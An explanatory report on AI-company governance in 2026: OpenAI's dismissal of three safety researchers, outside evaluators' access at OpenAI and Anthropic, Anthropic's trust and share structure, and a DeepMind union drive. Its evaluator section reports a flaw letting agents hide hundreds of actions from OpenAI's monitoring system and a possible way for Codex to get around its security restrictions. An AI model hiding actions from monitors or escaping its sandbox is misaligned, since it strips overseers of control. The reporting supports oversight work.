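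## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers and the access of outside evaluators

At the start of October 2026, nine months after Beiermeister's dismissal, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the same hour. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext. Balesni and Korbak had both dealt with outside safety researchers as part of their jobs, and OpenAI had just promised to give outside researchers much more access. The case therefore affects what OpenAI's staff will dare to tell those researchers.

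### The researchers and their work

Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. People can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before either man joined OpenAI, they were lead authors on a paper urging companies to keep this reasoning readable. Wang was a co-author.

Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he tried to find out why the reasoning of its Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, when OpenAI let it investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, worked on that investigation too. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI she helped run the programme that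 writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to Korbak and colleagues, she coined the term "pacing", which July's open letter on slowing AI development made popular.

All three had voiced their worries in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, collected some of their posts. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. These posts are consistent with either side's account. OpenAI had evidently tolerated open criticism from current employees, but a manager who wanted fewer critics could also have used the posts to identify them.

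### The leak inquiry and the letter

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, published later in October, gives the fullest account of the events before the dismissals. That summer, employees of several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

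By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, he sent him a version without company secrets.

METR had meanwhile contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

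On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak. Later in September its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically.

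A week later OpenAI summoned the three again, to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Journal published the first report on 1 October. Koch et al. (2026) pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that this was two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators.

The three then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI had seen their letter by 7 October, when a research leader sent staff a memo about it. The three published the letter the next day, and OpenAI replied on X on 9 October. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the reply, in which the company said it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation" and not for raising safety concerns.

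### What each side says

OpenAI has never said publicly what information it believes the researchers mishandled. In its first statement, it mentioned policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. On 9 October it referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". KJZZ reported that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

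The researchers say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being The Information's source, and say the article damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt denies giving the site anything confidential, and all four have an interest in denying a leak. But OpenAI did not accuse the three of leaking to journalists in its reply of 9 October, so identifying someone else as the source would not settle whether they broke the company's rules.

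Korbak says OpenAI told him he had used "unsanctioned channels" to deal with a third party, and he and Balesni say leaders cited the disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice". They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, and Ilya Sutskever took a similar precaution with his memo to OpenAI's board in 2023, but they also stop an employer from checking what its employees sent. Deleting the messages has probably destroyed some of the best evidence of what they contained.

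Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, reported it within minutes and shared its contents with nobody. OpenAI later said it didn't have a problem with the access itself, but it has not said what else she did, which makes its complaint against her harder to understand.

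All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him "no details on what I said or did or when". The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a good reason not to publish the details but doesn't explain why the three could not have them. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not claim to have told them about the further breach of trust it mentioned on 9 October. The letter also complains of a rumour inside the company about a shared board-level memo, which the three say nobody had raised with them.

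The two sides also disagree about what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies "clear". According to Korbak and colleagues, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the company was developing its policies for it "in real time". Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Both descriptions of the rules could be accurate, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule against revealing secrets but no settled rule on what METR's contact could tell METR. Also, permission to discuss one proposal with Greenblatt would not have covered everything Balesni might have said to him.

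Neither OpenAI nor the researchers dispute that the company dismissed the three together after a security investigation, that Korbak's job included dealing with outsiders, that he did so partly on Signal, or that Wang had access to an executive's email. Both sides also say they agree with the letter's three recommendations, which are to admit outside evaluators, keep models' reasoning readable, and support open discussion between OpenAI's safety staff and outside researchers.

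A few documents could settle much of what is still unclear. The most useful would be the information policy in force in August and September, the instructions Korbak received as METR's contact, the authorisation Balesni describes, the IT department's record of Wang's request and the investigators' findings. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, using the app would do little to explain the dismissals.

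These papers would show whether the three researchers broke the rules, but might not show why OpenAI dismissed them instead of warning them. Perhaps only the managers who made that decision know the reason.

### How a justified dismissal can still silence people

Even if OpenAI is right that one of the three sent an outsider a description of Astra's design, a colleague who deals with evaluators knows only that three people who criticised the company and worked with outsiders lost their jobs on the same afternoon. If she can't tell which of their actions got them dismissed, the safest course is to avoid all of them. She may stop answering evaluators' questions that OpenAI would have been happy for her to answer.

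Wang described this risk on X, telling those still at OpenAI that "you could be next, without being told why". Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is a party to the dispute. OpenAI says safety debates happen there every day and are "often spirited and highly critical". Mowshowitz observed that people at OpenAI were not commenting on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, agreed with the company, or preferred not to discuss colleagues in public.

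Mowshowitz also argues that OpenAI's support for the letter's recommendations proves little, because it would have claimed to support them anyway. He thinks the company needs to make a large enough sacrifice to convince employees that criticism is still safe. He accepts that there may be legal, ethical and practical reasons for its silence. He also suggests that OpenAI learned from its dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the company told him exactly why he was dismissed. The explanation made the company look worse. Lawyers might reasonably conclude that a vague explanation is safer, but it leaves the remaining staff without a rule to follow.

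Written grounds could help even if they were kept private. If OpenAI had given Korbak a dated list of the messages it objected to, he could have accepted the list or pointed to the instruction that permitted each one. The company might also have discovered a mistake before dismissing him. The drawback for the company is that written grounds would commit it to an explanation that a court might later test.

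An independent review could do more for the employees who remain. Without revealing secrets, a reviewer could read the policies and any surviving messages, then say publicly whether there had been a serious breach and whether OpenAI had treated similar cases alike. But if OpenAI alone chose the reviewer and published only its own summary, as it did with WilmerHale's findings on Altman, employees would have little more evidence than they have now.

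The three also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could do this without reopening their cases or admitting any error.

### No public answer from the three bodies

None of the three bodies appears to have answered the letter publicly. OpenAI presented its reply of 9 October as a note from its research leaders, so the only public answer came from the company's managers. The Safety and Security Committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have looked into the matter privately, but employees deciding whether to approach it would not know.

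As of December 2026, there was no public sign that the three had sued OpenAI or that any official body was investigating their dismissal. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He also accused OpenAI of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Nothing public connects the lawsuit with the dismissals, but because it concerns OpenAI's culture, it could bring internal documents into court, as Musk's case did.

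### The terms for outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company could, in principle, hear from employees who don't trust the company's own committees. On 12 September, Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a "great idea", but the details were harder to agree on. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites the agency's earlier finding that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets.

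The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR, a three-week pilot at OpenAI and the programme OpenAI announced in November. For the November programme, it lists Apollo Research's terms, which have been described in the most detail. All three arrangements were voluntary, so the companies could presumably have ended any of them early.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's summer pilot | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
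|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What may staff tell them? | What they would tell colleagues, with some exceptions | Some technical staff could talk to them | Approved staff can talk to them; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redactions it can dispute publicly | OpenAI could redact an agreed summary | Apollo, subject to redactions whose effect it can explain |
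| When does access end? | No end date announced | It ended after three weeks | After four months |

### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

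The OpenAI researchers had been worried about architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. Under the last exception, an Anthropic employee with the same worry could not show METR the design that prompted it, though METR could still examine how a finished model behaved. Anthropic justifies the exception by arguing that architectural secrets are especially likely to leak and would be valuable to rivals.

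Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents or practices. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This removes an obvious financial motive for METR to be lenient. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't choose its regulator.

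METR published its first two assessments under these arrangements on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) used internal data and about fifteen staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

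METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the assessment, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. The work began in August, so earlier terms may have applied, but if Anthropic keeps this right, its promise of narrow redactions will mean little. METR did tell readers that there were redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

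In the other assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR openly disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models might already have crossed. The review is close to a minority report, since anyone can read both METR's view and Anthropic's. None of OpenAI's safety committees has published anything comparable.

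### OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood

OpenAI's pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and their company-issued devices never left the building.

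The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around its security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. These were serious problems, and OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting people who could find them.

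The public learned about the flaws on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, though they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. METR said that OpenAI had removed some findings, but it had no right to describe the removals and so could not tell readers whether they changed the overall picture.

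The Hugging Face investigation also had strict limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on site and later extended this to six. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Greenblatt said was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. These conditions made it especially valuable to have a contact inside OpenAI who could explain the records, which was Korbak's role.

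### The November programme

On 16 November OpenAI announced that it would admit evaluators from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. This addressed the dismissed researchers' worst fear, that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and could choose what to prioritize within the agreed access. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

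Critics said the programme gave evaluators far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people it had not already approved. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge.

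According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also approve each member of the research teams in many cases. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo's own description confirms some of the restrictions the magazine criticises. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

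Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list thinks her team skipped an important test. She can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, so the company will know she made contact. After what happened to Korbak and Balesni, she might decide not to risk it.

An approved engineer could speak to Apollo more easily, but Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. This rule has a sensible purpose, since an evaluator shouldn't present one employee's mistaken recollection as a finding. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might still not learn what the engineer said.

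These terms make it clearer whom staff may talk to, which is part of what the three researchers had asked for, but they don't provide the open exchange with outside researchers that the letter also asked for. Outsiders can't tell whether the leak inquiry made OpenAI more restrictive. The company was already trying to limit what METR could see during the summer.

Goodfire, by contrast, analyses the inner workings of AI models. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some. Thezvi thought this looked like contract work. He also passed on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer makes it awkward for the company to criticise OpenAI.

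In September, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee has. Two months later it accepted less access in its pilot with OpenAI, although *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits publicly. Apollo regards the pilot as a first step towards broader access, so it will write its reports while hoping that OpenAI invites it back.

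## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its internal reporting channel

Apollo's access to OpenAI depends on an invitation, as does METR's access to Anthropic. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are in a stronger position because they hold a share that lets them choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic disclosed much more about that share in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The prospectus also gave the founders a powerful share of their own.

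### How the Trust chooses directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's commercial arm. Its directors may balance stockholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its mission, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can therefore give up some profit for safety, but if stockholders alone elect the board, they can replace directors who give up too much.

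Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, that only the Trust can hold, as the company's lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The number of directors the Trust could elect was to rise in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, until it controlled a majority of the board.

The Trust now has a single Class T share, with no expiry date and no claim on profits, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees use it to elect and remove most of the board's directors, and other shareholders elect the rest.

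The Trust chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, for Anthropic's board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis. He has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry that must prove its products are safe before selling them. Narasimhan sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Hastings is the lead independent director.

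The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders, but Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). When Anthropic first described the Trust, it said trustees would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but such notice would not necessarily cover a failed safety test.

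### Who the trustees are

Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. The trustees had also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert on law and international affairs, but Lichtenberg does not list him among the four.

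These trustees are distinguished people with reputations to protect, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". It once had more safety expertise, as one of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. A trustee does not need to understand every evaluation to choose good directors, but a trustee who knows the field can more easily choose someone able to challenge Anthropic's researchers.

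Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company can give its opinion on appointments but has no vote. It is unclear how much its opinion counts, or whether the trustees have ever appointed someone it opposed. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and regularly evaluate one another.

Under that system, trustees don't need the approval of Anthropic's managers to stay, but one who annoys the other trustees could lose the seat within a year. This helps the group remove idle members but gives a lone dissenter little protection. Outsiders also have no obvious way to correct the membership if the trustees keep choosing people who think alike.

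The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are separate from the directors they elect, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the OpenAI company's board.

### Who can overrule the Trust

From the start, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance present this as a safeguard for stockholders. The required majority was to grow over time because they expected the company to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. They called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment", and a company might reasonably want a way out of an experiment that goes badly.

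Longterm Wiki records that until November 2025 one route to an amendment required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and some non-voting stock. Another required majorities of both the founders' stock and the investors' preferred stock. The Trust was therefore weakest in its early years, when the trustees were still learning how to use it.

The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not published the Trust's details or shown that trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The criticism was fair, because outsiders could not calculate how many investors it would take to overrule the trustees.

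In September 2026, before its listing, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve a new structure that gave the founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under the new structure, the company has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | At most 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
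| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on a few specified matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors |

The seven founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can direct the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company, by Lichtenberg's figures. The founders can win a general shareholder vote even if every other investor opposes them.

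According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, founders cannot use the general vote to choose the Trust's directors, and the Class T share has its own amendment conditions. But thezvi finds that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. An early employee who pledged a large holding could have far more voting power than a recent recruit.

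This gives Anthropic's staff an unusual formal role in the company's governance. OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, but they brought Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust by voting. They would know more about the company than outside investors do, which is a good reason to involve them. But one side of the dispute would include their bosses, so it matters whether managers could find out how each person voted.

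The founders' power could last for decades. If fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would keep its share, and ordinary shareholders would then elect the remaining directors in three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it difficult to take over those seats quickly.

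Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). If the main threat to safety is investors who want faster profits, giving the founders a share of control makes sense, because their share and the Trust's both keep control from investors. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. But if the founders wanted to release a dangerous model, the Trust would be the main internal check on them, and they would already have part of what they needed to overrule it.

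Under Nasdaq's rules, the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which need not have a fully independent committee for nominating directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on that committee. She could not have served on it without the Trust.

### If the Trust's directors tried to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic's board has nine members, five chosen by the Trust and four elected by the other shareholders. Management wants to release a new model in two weeks. The Trust's five directors think the model's safeguards are too weak and want three more months of testing.

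The directors first have to learn about the weak safeguards. They would probably hear from management through the safety and risk committee, and could compare that account with METR's published reviews. If managers described the safeguards as adequate and nobody contradicted them, the five directors might approve the release.

If they know, they can outvote the other four and order management to wait. They would have a good legal defence if investors sued, because a public benefit corporation's directors may put the public ahead of short-term profit. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. If the chief executive released the model anyway, the board could dismiss him, but the trustees could not.

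Some of the largest shareholders would have few ways to respond. Amazon and Google, which are important suppliers as well as investors, could complain, but their Class N stock has no general vote. The founders could win a shareholder vote, but they could use it to replace only four directors, all of whom already agree with them.

The founders might then ask the trustees to replace the five directors, which the trustees have the power to do. The trustees don't depend on the founders for money or for their seats, but they could still be persuaded that the directors were being too cautious. They would hear a polished case from executives they speak to regularly, and perhaps nothing from the engineer who ran the tests.

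If the trustees refused, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. Organising that vote might take longer than the three months of testing, in which case the directors would have won. Even so, the threat of a vote may lead directors who expect to lose it to settle for three weeks of testing, and no outsider would know that they had wanted three months.

A 5–4 majority is also fragile, since the founders would need to persuade only one director. thezvi describes one of the seats in the Trust's majority as "trickier" than the others. The founders and their allies could threaten to resign too, as Altman's supporters did. If the Trust's directors told employees early, and in some detail, why they wanted to wait, they would have a better chance of surviving such a threat than OpenAI's directors had.

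### No public disagreement so far

The Trust does not appear to have publicly opposed Anthropic's management, though there have been at least two occasions when it might have. One was the founders' request for voting control. The other was version 3 of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026 and removed the company's earlier promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate.

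The trustees may have argued against either change privately, or thought both were right. A pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals carried on. But the Trust publishes no minutes or votes, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether the trustees oversaw the company carefully, objected privately and lost, or were indifferent.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic", accusing the company of quietly abandoning earlier commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the Nobel prize-winning economist Oliver Hart among the statement's signatories. Some other signatories, including a co-founder of xAI, have worked for Anthropic's competitors, but they disagree with one another about how fast AI should advance, so commercial rivalry is unlikely to explain the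 whole statement.

Dario Amodei had already answered a similar list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, one of the lawyers who audited OpenAI's restructuring. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed costly decisions such as delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. These decisions show that Anthropic's managers sometimes give up money for their principles, but not what happens when the Trust and the managers disagree about what those principles require.

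That conflict is also hard to judge from the mission alone. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. According to experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. A director who wants to delay a release and one who wants to sell a medical breakthrough sooner could both say they were serving humanity.

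### Reporting breaches of the safety policy

Directors and trustees can act on a problem only if someone tells them about it. Anthropic set up an internal channel for this purpose in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, employees could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. Anthropic promised to investigate reports and protect those who made them from retaliation.

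The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. A report about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors. The policy did not give employees a direct channel to the Trust. But before releasing a model under the policy, the chief executive and the officer had to share their decision and the supporting report with both the board and the Trust, along with any feedback from staff.

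Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause could still raise those concerns and reveal that the clause existed. OpenAI's exit agreements had forbidden both until May of that year.

The choice of officer was a weakness. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. He knew the technology well and had the authority to fix problems, but he also helped decide whether to release models, and he is now one of the seven people who control the Class F share. An employee who thought the founders were moving too fast would have been reporting that concern to a founder. Employees could bypass him to complain about his conduct, but it is less clear that they could do so if they thought he had made the wrong decision in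 good faith.

Version 3 rewrote the policy, so some of the 2024 terms may not have survived. Its best-known change, the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause, also affects what an employee can report. Suppose an engineer believes that Anthropic is training a model without adequate safeguards. Before February 2026, she could have argued that the company was breaking that promise. Now her managers could agree that the safeguards are inadequate and still tell her that continuing breaks no rule. She could report a false statement in one of Anthropic's risk reports, but her main objection would be a disagreement with company policy.

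### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before version 3 took effect. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere. Safety researchers at OpenAI also left around that time, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covered the departures together.

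Sharma did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. He said he was proud of his work on transparency inside the company, which suggests he had tried to improve it before leaving. His letter is too general to support speculation, based on its timing, that he objected to version 3.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned on 8 September in a series of X posts viewed millions of times. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards systems that could improve themselves. He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade ends, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*.

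Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote the most prominent reply from inside the company. He said Coxon was right about what AI developers believe, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This is some evidence that Anthropic's employees can discuss the danger openly. But Hubinger was agreeing with a general fear that the company's leaders have also expressed, and it would take more courage to tell the public that a specific model should not have been released.

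Sceptics thought Coxon had revealed very little. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article by amuseonx, reports that when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." David Sacks, a White House adviser, questioned what Coxon had revealed, and according to the article, Coxon had produced no hidden memo or incident. It also suggests that advocacy groups helped spread his posts. Even if they did, his warning could still be right, and an employee can sincerely object to a company's whole strategy without having discovered any misconduct.

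Coxon's answer to WIRED suggests that the reporting channel would have been of little use to him. The channel is for reporting breaches of policy, such as a skipped test, but he objected to Anthropic taking part in the race at all. Neither he nor Sharma is publicly known to have used the channel, though an anonymous report would leave no public trace.

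## The union campaign at Google DeepMind and employees' open letters

Coxon objected to his employer's whole strategy and left. Some Google DeepMind employees in London object as strongly to the company's work for the American and Israeli militaries, but they have tried to gain a say in it while keeping their jobs. In November 2026 two unions asked a British tribunal to make Google negotiate with them. If they succeeded, DeepMind would be the first frontier lab with a union, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). But British law would require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and the campaign is mostly about military work.

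### From a staff letter to a tribunal

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the lab's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. Ten years later, staff worried that Google was selling that technology to armed forces through its cloud contracts. About 200 people, or 5% of the lab, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 asking DeepMind's leaders to deny military users access to its AI and to set up a new governance body to keep them out in future.

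Google answered that it followed its AI principles and that its contract with the Israeli government was not directed at sensitive military work. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that one signatory told Time this statement was "so specifically unspecific" that staff learned nothing from it. Another said the leadership had given no meaningful response to the letter.

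In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It had made the pledge after staff protested against a Pentagon project called Maven. While the pledge was in place, signatories of the 2024 letter could argue that Google was breaking its own rules. Afterwards, critics also had to argue that Google should have such rules, much as Anthropic's employees did once their company had withdrawn its promise to pause. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, dates the start of the union drive to this change.

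In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Within days, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition. On 5 May, the CWU and a larger union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly.

The 98% is a share of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted, not of all staff. The union's statement *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) does not give the number of voters. Because only union members voted, Google was right to say that month that its employees had not yet voted on whether to unionise.

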